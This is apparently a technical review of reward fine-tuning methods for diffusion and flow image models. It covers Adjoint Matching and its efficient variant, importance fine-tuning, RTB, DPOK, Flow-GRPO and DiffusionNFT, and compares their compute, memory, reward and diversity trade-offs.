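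The bias disappears when the starting noise and the final image are independent, because Z(z₁) is then the same for every z₁. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For a rectified flow whose network predicts the direction v = ε − x₀, their memoryless schedule is

σ(t)² = 2t/(1 − t), with b(z, t) = −2 v_base(z, t) − z/(1 − t).

The noise level is unbounded at the start of sampling and falls to zero at the final image. This sampler is the time reversal of a process that turns an image into noise. That process erases all information about the image, so in reverse the final image doesn't depend on the starting noise. For diffusion models, the standard stochastic sampler, DDPM, already has this property in the limit of small steps. Flow models and deterministic samplers need to switch to this noise schedule.

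Some other schedules are also memoryless, but only this one lets a developer train the model with noise and then sample with any amount of it. With none, the model generates images deterministically.

As a test, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a model with constant noise (σ = 1). It reached an ImageReward score of 0.01, compared with 0.88 for the memoryless schedule. The lower score fits the theory, but the schedule also changes the size of the training signal, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The paper's noise-free results for the constant schedule are identical to those of a different experiment, probably because of a copying error.

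Memoryless sampling needs many steps. With 40 steps, the base model scored −1.38 with memoryless noise and −0.92 without noise, but at 100 steps the two scores were equal. The researchers also added 1/40 to both t and 1 − t in the noise formula. The exact schedule would hardly let the tuned model depart from the base model in the last steps, and changing it there made training much faster. However, the modified schedule no longer quite satisfies the theorem.

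### The lean adjoint

The best steering has a known form. Let H(z, t) be the average of exp(βr(x₀)) over the images that the base model reaches from latent z. Then

u*(z, t) = σ(t) ∇_z log H(z, t),

which points towards latents from which high rewards are likely. Nobody can compute H exactly, but single trajectories give an estimate of its gradient. Hold the noise draws fixed and write

g_t = β (∂x₀/∂z_t)ᵀ ∇r(x₀)

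for the reward gradient carried back from the image to z_t through the base model. The gradient of H is the base model's average of exp(βr) g_t. Dividing by H turns this into a weighted average, and the weights exp(βr) convert base trajectories into those of the optimally steered sampler. Therefore

u*(z, t) = σ(t) · (average of g_t over optimal trajectories through z).

The vector g_t is the lean adjoint, up to a sign. The ordinary adjoint also contains derivatives of the steering term and of its cost. Those extra contributions average to zero at the optimum, so the lean version leaves them out. Each update then has four steps:

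1. Generate a trajectory with the current model and memoryless noise, without tracking gradients, and store the latents.
2. Decode and score the image, and set g₀ = β ∇r(x₀).
3. Carry the gradient back towards the noise with g_{t+h} = g_t + h [∂b(z_t, t)/∂z_t]ᵀ g_t.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce Σ_t ‖u_θ(z_t, t) − σ(t) g_t‖², where u_θ = 2(v_base − v_θ)/σ(t).

The latents and targets are constants in step 4, so this is an ordinary regression, much like the one used in pretraining. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the expected loss has only one stationary point, the optimal steering. Until training reaches that point, though, g_t is not the true gradient of the objective. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes it as a surrogate with the right fixed point. The same paper gives versions of the loss for other noise schedules, but the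 bias from the starting noise can return under those schedules.

Dropping the extra terms helped considerably. With β = 12,500 and about 42 hours of training, Adjoint Matching reached an ImageReward score of 0.78 on noise-free samples, compared with −0.25 for the ordinary adjoint and −0.55 for full backpropagation of the same objective. Full backpropagation was unstable at the usual learning rate, so it ran at half that rate, which may explain part of its lower score.

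In these runs, the lean adjoint grew roughly exponentially as it was computed backward toward the noise. The researchers therefore capped each term of the loss, and terms that hit the cap contribute no gradient. Nearly all terms from the last ten steps stayed below the cap, but only about a quarter of those from the first ten did. Training therefore still favoured the late steps, which mainly control texture, though less strictly than DRaFT-K does.

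Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Fine-tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models*, later derived a bound on this growth. For a rectified flow at unit scale, the lean adjoint is at most

(1 − t) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

times as large as the reward gradient at the image. This factor never exceeds 1.21 and falls to zero at pure noise. The proof assumes that the base distribution has a single, sharply curved peak. Images for a prompt form many clusters, so the bound holds at best while a trajectory stays near one of them. It doesn't rule out the growth seen in 2024.

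### Memory and time

Step 3 runs one backward pass through the base model per sampling step and stores only one step's activations at a time, so its peak activation memory is about the same as that of full backpropagation with checkpointing.

The running times were close too. On two 80 GB A100s with 40 images per update, Adjoint Matching took 156 seconds per update, checkpointed full backpropagation took 152 and the ordinary adjoint method took 204. The Adjoint Matching time reflects computing the regression loss at only 20 of the 40 steps, the last ten and a random ten of the others. Adjoint Matching trains more effectively than checkpointed backpropagation while using about the same computing resources.

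Like reward backpropagation, the method needs a differentiable reward, since every target starts from ∇r(x₀).

### Reward against variety

The 2024 experiments used Meta's flow model, with ImageReward as the reward and 40,000 training prompts. The table shows results with memoryless sampling noise and no guidance. HPSv2 scores and diversity are multiplied by 100.

| Model | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity | Training time |
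|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.38 | 16.2 | 53.6 | – |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1,000 | 0.55 | 24.1 | 40.9 | 43 hours |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 2,500 | 0.76 | 24.9 | 37.1 | 43 hours |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 12,500 | 0.88 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 43 hours |
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | 0.91 | 23.6 | 35.2 | 10 hours |
| DRaFT-1, 4,000 updates | 1.36 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 39 hours |

The diversity measure averages squared distances, so it exaggerates losses compared with measures used elsewhere. At β = 12,500 it fell by 36%, which is equivalent to a drop of about 20% in ordinary distance.

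A larger β increased reward and reduced variety, as expected. But at nearly equal ImageReward scores, Adjoint Matching and the shorter DRaFT-1 run kept the same amount of variety. Adjoint Matching scored better on HPSv2, which neither method trained on, so it seems to have exploited the reward model less. It took over four times as long to reach these results.

As with the noise sampler at β = 30, none of these models can be close to the reward-tilted distribution, which at such large β would contain almost only the highest-scoring images. At β = 12,500, raising the learning rate by half, with slightly more momentum, increased the ImageReward score from 0.88 to 1.13 and cut diversity from 34.5 to 26.7. The outcome depended on both the reward weight and the amount of training, much as DRaFT's results depend on early stopping.

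Raising the guidance scale after training reduced diversity more than raising β did, and it gained less reward. On noise-free samples at β = 12,500, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 5 improved the ImageReward score from 0.78 to 1.01 but lowered diversity from 37.2 to 23.5. Raising β from 1,000 to 12,500 without guidance improved the score by 0.32 points and lowered diversity by 5.9 points.

In a 2026 study, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues repeated the test on public models, again with ImageReward as the reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts and generated 10 images for each of 100 validation prompts. They used reward weights of 1, 10, 32 and 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 100, 316 and 1,000 for Stable Diffusion 3. Plots of DreamSim diversity against quality scores showed the same trade-off as in 2024.

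The best amount of sampling noise depended on the model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, noise-free sampling gave better ImageReward and HPSv2 scores, while memoryless noise gave better CLIP similarity to the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3, most of the best combinations of quality and diversity used memoryless noise. Increasing the variance of the starting noise from 1 to 1.5 during training made no clear difference.

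### Efficient Adjoint Matching

Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, reduce the cost by measuring the steering against a simpler process. In the original method, the base model's network is part of the drift b, so step 3 has to differentiate that network again and again. Shin and colleagues replace b with a drift that just multiplies the latent by a number depending on t. The whole backward pass then collapses into one multiplication:

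g_t = g₀ · c(1 − t) / (c(1 − t)² + t²).

Without steering, this simpler process ends in a Gaussian of variance c instead of in images. The reward needs a correction for this:

g₀ = β ∇r(x₀) + ∇ log p_base(x₀) + x₀/c.

The last term cancels the Gaussian and the middle term replaces it with the base distribution, so the optimum is again the reward-tilted distribution. The density p_base is intractable, but a denoising network in effect estimates the gradient of its logarithm.

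The new method also doesn't need to store a trajectory. It generates an image with a deterministic solver in 10 model evaluations, compared with 40 for Adjoint Matching, then mixes in fresh noise to get z_t directly.

Shin and colleagues prove that both methods have the same optimal trajectories, but the proof covers an idealised version. The noised images follow the right distribution only once the model is optimal, and convergence is not guaranteed. The program also estimates ∇ log p_base at the noised latent instead of at the image, which adds bias. Estimating it at the image is less biased but did worse in practice, with a PickScore of 21.8 against 23.2, and often produced corrupted pictures. Finally, the program scales the reward term by a factor that varies with t, so no single β describes the target exactly.

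They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with LoRA at 512 × 512 pixels, using four A100s and β = 2,000.

| | Adjoint Matching | Efficient Adjoint Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations per trajectory | 40 | 10 |
| Time for trajectories, per update | 16.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Time for adjoints, per update | 34.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Peak memory, trajectories | 27.4 GB | 27.2 GB |
| Peak memory, adjoints | 73.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
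| Whole run | 64 GPU-hours | 16 GPU-hours |

The two phases together became ten times faster, but the whole run became only four times faster because both methods still compute the reward gradient and backpropagate the regression loss. The memory figures also leave out these shared steps, so peak memory for a complete update probably fell by less than the reduction in the table. Simply cutting Adjoint Matching to 10 evaluations did not help. Both the images and the adjoints became less accurate, so it needed 80 GPU-hours to reach the same PickScore.

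The next table gives scores on DrawBench prompts, with and without guidance at a scale of 3.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.34 | −0.58 | 0.214 | 0.226 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.00 | 0.97 | 0.292 | 0.259 |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching | 23.16 | 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.252 |
| Base model, guided | 21.82 | 0.65 | 0.265 | 0.275 |
| Adjoint Matching, guided | 23.05 | 1.15 | 0.297 | 0.275 |
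| Efficient Adjoint Matching, guided | 23.25 | 1.19 | 0.309 | 0.273 |

The faster method, Efficient Adjoint Matching, lost almost no quality. Fine-tuning with it raised PickScore by 2.8 points without guidance, but by only 1.4 when both the original and fine-tuned models used guidance. In the guided comparison, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, did not improve. Shin and colleagues reported no diversity scores, so the shortcut's effect on variety is unknown.

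The fourfold saving carried over to two versions of SANA, a text-to-image model with a different architecture. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, Efficient Adjoint Matching reached a PickScore of 23.43 in 30 GPU-hours, compared with 23.36 in 120 GPU-hours for Adjoint Matching. However, it adds a setting, the variance c, that strongly affects results. In theory c has no effect on the optimum, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore was 22.5 at c = 0.002, 23.2 at c = 0.02 and 22.0 at c = 1.

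## Importance fine-tuning compared with three other methods

A developer can also move a model toward the reward-tilted distribution by generating many images, keeping a subset that resembles that distribution, and training on the subset with the ordinary denoising loss from pretraining. Choosing which images to keep is difficult. In *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025) choose them using importance weights, which correct for the difference between the distribution that produced a sample and the desired one. They compare their method with DPOK, relative trajectory balance (RTB) and Adjoint Matching on the same base model.

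### Weighting whole trajectories

The ideal weight for an image is its probability under the reward-tilted distribution divided by its probability under the current generator. Neither probability is computable for a finished image, so the method weights trajectories. With R again standing for log p_θ − log p_base of the whole trajectory, the weight is, up to a constant,

w = exp(β r(x₀, c) − R).

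RTB minimises the variance of this same exponent, changing the generator until the exponent is constant. Importance fine-tuning instead uses the exponent's current values to choose training images.

Each round starts by sampling trajectories from the current model and computing a weight w for each one. The program then accepts each image with probability min(w/k, 1), where k is a threshold, and trains on the accepted images with the denoising loss. The next round samples from the updated model.

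Suppose that β = 2 and the current model has produced four images. The threshold is the largest weight, 7.39.

| Image | Reward r | R | Weight w | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 61% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.39 | 100% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 22% |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 8% |

Image A has the highest reward, but B has the highest weight because the current model already over-represents A, following its trajectory e^1.5 (about 4.5) times as often as the base model does. The program keeps 1.9 images on average, and the most likely training set is A and B.

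Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of images when all weights are the same. Here it is 2.6 out of 4. If R for image B were −3 instead of 0, its weight would be 148 and the effective sample size would fall to 1.1. The program could then either train on little besides B or lower the threshold, which treats all weights above it as equal and moves the accepted images away from the intended proportions.

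The effective sample shrinks quickly as the weights become more uneven. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective sample is about exp(−s²) of the total, which leaves 47 of 128 images at s = 1 and about two at s = 2. R would depend only on the finished image if training fully succeeded, because the denoising loss teaches the generator to reach each image by the reverse of the noising process. Training is incomplete in practice, so R also varies with the random draws made during sampling. As with RTB, this variation could have a standard deviation of about 45 once the generator has moved far from the base model. Which images the model trains on would then depend mostly on sampling noise, unless β were very large.

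### Why the reward alone is not enough

A simpler program would ignore R and select by reward. If it accepts images in proportion to exp(βr) and learns the accepted set perfectly, the first round gives the reward-tilted distribution. But the second round tilts that result again, and after n rounds the generator samples

p_base(x | c) · exp(nβ r(x, c)), up to a constant.

Without the term R, 25 rounds would multiply the reward weight by 25. R prevents this by lowering the weight of images that earlier rounds have already made more common. Once the generator samples from the reward-tilted distribution, all the weights are equal and selection becomes random.

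Denker and colleagues presented an early version of the method at an ICLR 2025 workshop, including a toy problem with several separate clusters of good samples. Selecting by reward alone collapsed to the best cluster, while using the full weights gave a more accurate mix. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, an ICLR 2026 paper, analyses the broader family of methods that train on samples kept by rejection sampling. These methods can also implicitly maximise a reward with a KL penalty, but the reward is a reshaped version of the original. For a single round, this is because accepting images with probability a(x) has the same effect as using a reward of log a(x).

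Denker and colleagues prove that no round of their method can lower its objective, which is the expected reward minus 1/β times the trajectory divergence from the base model. Each round selects images, which improves the objective, and then trains on them. The training can't make the objective worse because, among all generators that produce those images, one that reverses the noising process has the smallest trajectory divergence. The proof assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. In a test on enlarging photographs of flowers, the measured objective improved from round to round.

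On handwritten digits, the early version of importance fine-tuning earned a lower reward but matched the target better than a method that minimises the variance of the log-weights, much like one version of RTB. The task was to steer an unconditional generator towards even or odd digits, with a classifier's log-probability as the reward. Importance fine-tuning had a reward of −0.88, compared with −0.07 for the other method, and a Fréchet inception distance of 110, compared with 199 (lower is better). For single digits, the two methods were nearly equal on both measures.

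### The test on Stable Diffusion

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward and trained a separate LoRA for each of three prompts. These were "A green colored rabbit.", "Two roses in a vase." and "Two dogs in the park.", which test an unusual colour and counting to two. In each of 25 rounds, the program generated 128 images and set the threshold to accept the top 10%. Accepted images replaced the oldest ones in a buffer of 64. The program then took 40 gradient steps, using 64 images per step and a loss that included a KL penalty with weight 2.5.

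With these settings, a run generates 3,200 images, whereas the 2023 DPOK runs generated 20,000 per prompt. The run accepts about 320 of its images and draws 64,000 training examples from them over 1,000 gradient steps, so it uses each accepted image about 200 times on average. Repeating a few hundred images this often could plausibly reduce diversity, in addition to the loss that the reward tilt requires. Diversity for the rabbit prompt did fall during training. Denker and colleagues call this a known effect of LoRA, but Adjoint Matching also lost diversity when it trained all of a model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

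The comparison covered two methods that need no training. Best-of-K sampling generates K images, here six, and returns the one with the highest reward. FK-Steering runs several images in parallel and, during sampling, replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. Denker and colleagues also used six images for FK-Steering, instead of its usual four, and got slightly higher scores. They ran DPOK, RTB and Adjoint Matching from published code with the supplied settings, and tested Adjoint Matching both with all weights trained and with LoRA. The evaluation used 100 images per prompt.

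| Method | Needs reward gradient | Activation memory grows with | Training time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 9 GB |
| Best of 6 | No | – | None; sampling takes 6 times as long | – |
| DPOK, LoRA | No | Batch size | 28 hours | 34 GB |
| RTB, LoRA | No | Batch size × steps differentiated together | 17 hours | 20 GB |
| Adjoint Matching, all weights | Yes | Batch size | 4 hours | 36 GB |
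| Importance fine-tuning, LoRA | No | Batch size | 7 hours | 16 GB |

DPOK and Adjoint Matching ran on an A100, while importance fine-tuning ran on an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. The appendix describes DPOK as using a differentiable reward, but DPOK needs only the reward score.

Importance fine-tuning ended with lower diversity than DPOK and RTB on all three prompts, although the paper's text describes its diversity as comparable. On the rabbit prompt, DPOK had a higher reward than RTB. RTB's reward and diversity on that prompt are identical to those of Adjoint Matching with LoRA. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match on both averages, so this is probably a copying error that makes at least one of the two results wrong.

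Numbers from separate experiments give a rough sense of scale for the rabbit prompt. The first four rows come from *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, which introduced RTB, and the last comes from the workshop version of the importance fine-tuning paper.

| Method | Published reward weight | ImageReward | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 10 | 1.49 | 0.076 |
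| DDPO (no KL penalty) | 10 | 1.80 | 0.049 |
| RTB | 1 | 1.76 | 0.044 |
| RTB | 10 | 1.57 | 0.069 |
| Importance fine-tuning, early version | – | 0.67 | – |

The base model scored −0.11 in the RTB experiments and −0.18 in the workshop paper, so the starting points were similar. The early version of importance fine-tuning therefore gained about half as much reward as the other methods. The workshop average covers only 60 images, and the two studies used different settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

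Best-of-six sampling takes less computation than training for occasional use. Suppose each image takes 50 guided steps, with two network calls per step, and a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. An importance fine-tuning run then uses as much computation as generating 5,000 to 9,000 images, depending on how often it also runs the base model. Best-of-six generates five extra images for every one it returns, so training would save computation only after 1,000 to 1,800 finished images for the same prompt.

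### What the memory figures mean

Denker and colleagues state that the memory use of importance fine-tuning and DPOK grows only with the batch size. This is correct for both, because importance fine-tuning's denoising loss differentiates one network call per training image, and DPOK can process its sampling steps one at a time.

They are too pessimistic about RTB's memory use. Their claim that with trajectory balance "memory usage still grows linearly with trajectory length" holds only when a program backpropagates through every step at once. Venkatraman and colleagues propose accumulating RTB's gradient over small batches of steps, so that a longer trajectory adds training time but no memory, and their preliminary tests supported this. Their main experiments used a subset of 8 steps, which would not have had to grow with the trajectory either. With gradient accumulation, RTB's entry should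 therefore be the same as DPOK's.

The measured peaks also show that the scaling rule is a poor guide to total memory. DPOK supposedly scales better, but it used 34 GB, while RTB used 20 GB. The RTB repository gives both methods the same batch sizes, but Denker and colleagues ran DPOK from its original code, so different defaults may well account for the gap.

Part of Adjoint Matching's 36 GB comes from training all the weights. LoRA would remove nearly all of the roughly 10 GB that gradients and optimiser averages take, so Adjoint Matching with LoRA might need about 26 GB. That is still slightly too much for the RTX 4090 unless the developer also reduced the batch size or used checkpointing. Denker and colleagues warn that developers can trade memory for time in these ways. Their figures show that importance fine-tuning fits on a 24 GB card with its default settings, but not that it has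 the lowest possible memory use. The training times were measured on different GPUs, so they aren't directly comparable.

### What three prompts can establish

Each method has a setting that trades reward against diversity, but the comparison mostly tests only one value per method. In Venkatraman and colleagues' own experiments on the rabbit prompt, raising RTB's published β from 0.01 to 1 increased ImageReward from 0.49 to 1.76 and cut CLIP diversity to about a third, from 0.143 to 0.044. Ranking the methods would require varying this setting for each one and comparing diversity at equal reward.

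The methods were also tuned unequally. Denker and colleagues chose the settings for their own method but took those for DPOK and RTB from existing code. For Adjoint Matching, they used the variant that worked best in practice, which uses guidance to generate trajectories but not to compute the adjoints. The method's theory doesn't cover that combination.

Results also vary between studies. In the RTB paper, RTB outscored DPOK on the rabbit prompt by 1.76 to 1.49 at the default settings, but it ranked below DPOK in the later comparison, which used the same prompt, base model and reward model. If the duplicated result belongs to Adjoint Matching rather than RTB, this reversal may not exist. The RTB paper used one training run per prompt, so it doesn't show how much chance affected its scores.

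A wider test on small images found almost no difference between DPOK and RTB in mean diversity or mean reward. Venkatraman and colleagues steered an unconditional generator towards each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Mean diversity, measured with a different image network, was 0.242 for DPOK and 0.244 for RTB. Mean rewards were −2.4 and −2.2, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 0.9 across classes. DDPO reached a nearly perfect reward, but its diversity was only 0.158. A small study can show the effect of removing the KL penalty, but probably not the differences among methods that keep it.

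The comparison also uses ImageReward for both training and evaluation. A generator that exploits the reward model's quirks would therefore score better, and no second reward model or human raters checked for this. All three prompts describe simple contents that ImageReward can assess, so the results may not extend to style or complicated scenes. They do show that importance fine-tuning can correct simple errors without a reward gradient.

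Importance fine-tuning also depends on the base model producing some good images. If every image for a prompt fails, there are no useful ones to accept. Denker and colleagues suggest adding images from other sources, but this makes the importance weights more complicated. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, a December 2025 paper, also moves a model towards the reward-tilted distribution using only reward values, but tests the idea only on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

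### Guidance after fine-tuning

Stable Diffusion's usual guidance scale is 7.5. Denker and colleagues found that this can oversaturate images after fine-tuning, so they evaluated at 5.0. The workshop version of their paper had already shown a rabbit picture with exaggerated green.

High guidance can cause oversaturation even without reward training. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, treat it as a common problem in several ordinary models, including Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. They attribute it to redundant information building up in the image's low frequencies, which are its broad areas of colour and brightness.

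Training on guided images can make this worse. Guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by w. If training makes the prompted prediction reproduce guided images without guidance, the difference already includes that factor, and applying guidance again multiplies the original difference by about w², which is 25 for w = 5 and 56 for w = 7.5. The real increase is much smaller, because training never goes that far in one round and LoRA also changes the unprompted prediction, but it can accumulate over rounds. Equal importance weights would not stop it, because the denoising loss still trains the prompted prediction to match guided images even when selection is random.

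An experiment without any reward partly supports this account. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own guided images, all weighted equally. At a guidance scale of 4, the images became saturated and developed sharp geometric artefacts. At a scale of 2, they became blurry, which the multiplication argument doesn't predict. Perhaps a scale of 2 is too weak for this model, so its samples start out slightly blurred and training amplifies the blur. Both runs ended in abstract patterns after a few hundred rounds. Importance fine-tuning stops after 25 rounds, and its KL penalty and selection may also slow the drift.

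Turning guidance off is a remedy that sharply lowers test scores. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drops from 0.63 to 0.24 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the requested objects, and from 0.59 to 0.12 on rendering text. Training without guidance raised the task reward, but the images easily lost the surrounding scene. Another option is to keep training the unprompted prediction by hiding the prompt from some examples, as developers do in pretraining. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models with Conditional Contrast Regularization* (2026) uses this option as a baseline, but it still needs two network calls per sampling step. The paper's own method adds a regularisation term during training so that a single prompted call is enough.

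## Preference training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the fall in diversity

Since 2025, many reinforcement learning experiments have used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a rectified flow model, instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and have trained one generator on a large set of prompts rather than on one prompt at a time. The methods are online, so the generator keeps producing its own training images as it changes. Some runs use a preference model such as PickScore as the reward. Others use an automatic check, such as GenEval's test for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, or a text reader that compares the lettering in the image with that in the prompt. Diversity falls sharply under both kinds of reward.

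### Flow-GRPO

The usual sampler for a rectified flow takes steps of length h,

z_{t−h} = z_t − h v_θ(z_t, t, c),

with no step probabilities for a policy gradient to adjust. Jie Liu and colleagues got round this in 2025 with Flow-GRPO. The network's output v_θ also gives an estimate of the noise in the latent, ε̂ = z_t + (1 − t) v_θ. Their sampler removes slightly more of that noise than the deterministic one and adds fresh noise to make up for it:

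z_{t−h} = z_t − h [v_θ + (σ²/2t) ε̂] + √h σ ξ.

In the limit of small steps, the latents at every noise level keep the distribution they had under the deterministic sampler, whatever the value of σ. Choosing σ² = 2t/(1 − t) gives the memoryless sampler of Adjoint Matching. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so DPOK's policy gradient, clipped probability ratio and trajectory penalty all carry over. The penalty for one step works out as

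(h/2) · (1/σ + σ(1 − t)/2t)² · ‖v_θ − v_base‖²,

a weighted squared difference between the two networks' predictions.

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, which comes from language models. For each prompt the program generates a group of G images, often 24, and turns each score into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The numerator is LOOP's leave-one-out baseline up to a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ_r, departs from LOOP and discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.800, 0.801 and 0.802. The division also changes the reward weight from β to β/σ_r. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the optimal divergence from the base model was β²σ_r²/2. With the division it becomes β²/2 for every prompt,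 so training moves the generator as far on prompts whose scores differ only by noise as on any other.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried leaving the division out. When they trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, the HPSv3 score fell from the base model's 9.70 to 6.91 without the division and 6.73 with it. The division therefore accounts for little of the drop.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, from Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues, does without step probabilities. It takes a finished image x₀, mixes it with new noise ε, and trains the network on the result, as pretraining does. In pretraining the target would be ε − x₀. DiffusionNFT uses

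v_old + (A/ζ) · (ε − x₀ − v_old),

where v_old is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the generator, A is the group advantage clipped to between −1 and 1, and ζ is a constant, either 1 or 0.1. A good image pulls the network towards the direction that leads to it, and a bad image pushes it away. For an average image, A is zero and the target is just the old prediction. The original loss has two separate terms, but Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, show that it reduces to this regression. The released code also rescales the two terms by their errors, so there even an average image can push the network somewhere.

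The program uses only the finished image, so it can work with any sampler, including a deterministic one, and doesn't have to store trajectories. But the gradient is biased, because the program uses the denoising error in place of the image's log-probability, which the error only bounds.

The published loss also ties the generator only to a recent copy of itself, which produces v_old. This copy follows the generator, so it slows the drift from the base model but does not limit the total drift. Only the released code includes a term for the base model, with a default weight of 0.0001.

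### GPU-hours and memory

He and colleagues trained LoRA weights on eight A800 GPUs, at about 49 seconds per step including sampling. Plain Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 2,000 steps, which would take about 220 GPU-hours at that speed. The 600 steps they used for the text reward would take about 65 GPU-hours.

DiffusionNFT needs fewer updates than Flow-GRPO, and its developers report that it trains 24 times as fast. The gap was smaller in He and colleagues' runs, where DiffusionNFT reached 0.94 in 400 steps, a fifth as many as Flow-GRPO needed. If a step takes equally long in both methods, those 400 steps take about 44 GPU-hours.

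Flow-GRPO and RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching) need similar amounts of computation per image. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes and guidance is left out, Flow-GRPO with 10 sampling steps needs the equivalent of 50 forward passes per image: 10 to sample it, 30 to train on it and 10 for the base model's predictions. Passaro and colleagues used RAM, a close relative of DiffusionNFT, with 20 sampling steps and 8 noise levels per image. This takes 60 passes: 20 to sample, 24 to train and 16 for the predictions of the base model and the older copy. RAM's reported 52-fold speed-up over Flow-GRPO therefore comes almost entirely from needing 50 times fewer training steps.

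As with DPOK, activation memory does not have to grow with the number of sampling steps. With LoRA, the base model and the older copy share the frozen weights, so they add almost no memory. The savings over reward backpropagation can still be modest, as in the Wan2.1 video experiment.

### Why reward maximisation ends in one picture

Without a penalty, the generator with the highest average score produces only its top-scoring image, because any lower-scoring image would reduce the average. The title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) refers to this limit, since a Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at one point.

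Training approaches the limit gradually. Suppose each update could add a small number η times each image's score to its log-probability, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. After n updates, the generator would sample the reward-tilted distribution with β = nη, so training longer would have the same effect as a larger reward weight. A real network can't adjust each image separately, but the example explains why stopping early preserves variety.

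A KL penalty holds β at a finite value. The odds between two images under the optimal generator are then

p*(x)/p*(y) = [p_base(x)/p_base(y)] · exp(β [r(x, c) − r(y, c)]).

Suppose the base model draws two kinds of picture equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other, a difference too small for people to notice. At β = 10, the higher-scoring kind makes up 73% of the output. At β = 100, the other kind appears only about once in 22,000 images.

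Collapse is not inevitable at moderate β, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim. If the kind of image the reward favors makes up only 10% of the base model's output, a mild tilt toward it can raise its share to 50%, which increases variety. Variety falls only when the tilt pushes that share above 50%.

The penalty also increases very little when variety is lost. Suppose a generator stops making some images and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If the kept images had total probability m under the base model, the KL divergence is −log m. That is 0.7 nats when the lost images made up half of the base model's output, and 4.6 nats when they made up 99% of it. The small shifts in the DPOK example produce about 1,000 nats of trajectory divergence, so a penalty on trajectories can come mostly from changes that don't affect variety. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty's gradient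 comes only from images the generator still makes. Once a kind of picture has disappeared, no training sample pulls the generator back towards it.

### The first thirty updates

In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues published measurements of diversity during the training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The training used GenEval as the reward and RAM as the method, which resembles DiffusionNFT but explicitly penalizes departures from the base model's predictions. Each step used 24 images for each of 48 prompts and made a single weight update. Every 30 steps, the researchers generated 64 images for each of 256 GenEval prompts and 256 prompts from DrawBench, which was not used in training. They measured diversity with DreamSim and also computed ImageReward. The table gives averages over three runs.

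| Updates | ImageReward, GenEval prompts | DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | DreamSim diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.302 | 0.86 | 0.274 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 0.179 | 1.03 | 0.186 |
| 120 and later | 1.19–1.23 | 0.155–0.168 | 0.98–1.09 | 0.174–0.201 |

Diversity on the GenEval prompts fell by 41% in 30 updates, while ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose by 0.28. Most of this loss in diversity came well before the three runs reached a GenEval score of 0.95, which took between 100 and 210 updates, so stopping a little earlier would have prevented almost none of it.

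The reported ImageReward figure could not have revealed the fall in diversity, because it is an average of scores for single images. If 64 varied pictures average 1.12, then 64 copies of one picture that scores 1.12 have the same average. Diversity depends on how images differ from each other, and no average of single-image scores measures that, however accurate the scorer is.

Adding more rewards of the same type doesn't help preserve diversity either. Passaro and colleagues tested a released DiffusionNFT model trained on GenEval, PickScore and related preference rewards together. Its ImageReward was 1.48, the highest of any model they tested, but its diversity was only 0.102 on GenEval prompts and 0.106 on DrawBench. DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval alone scored 0.109 and 0.143. The model with several rewards lost more diversity on DrawBench even though they sampled it at a guidance scale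 of 1.0 instead of 4.5, and lower guidance normally makes images more varied.

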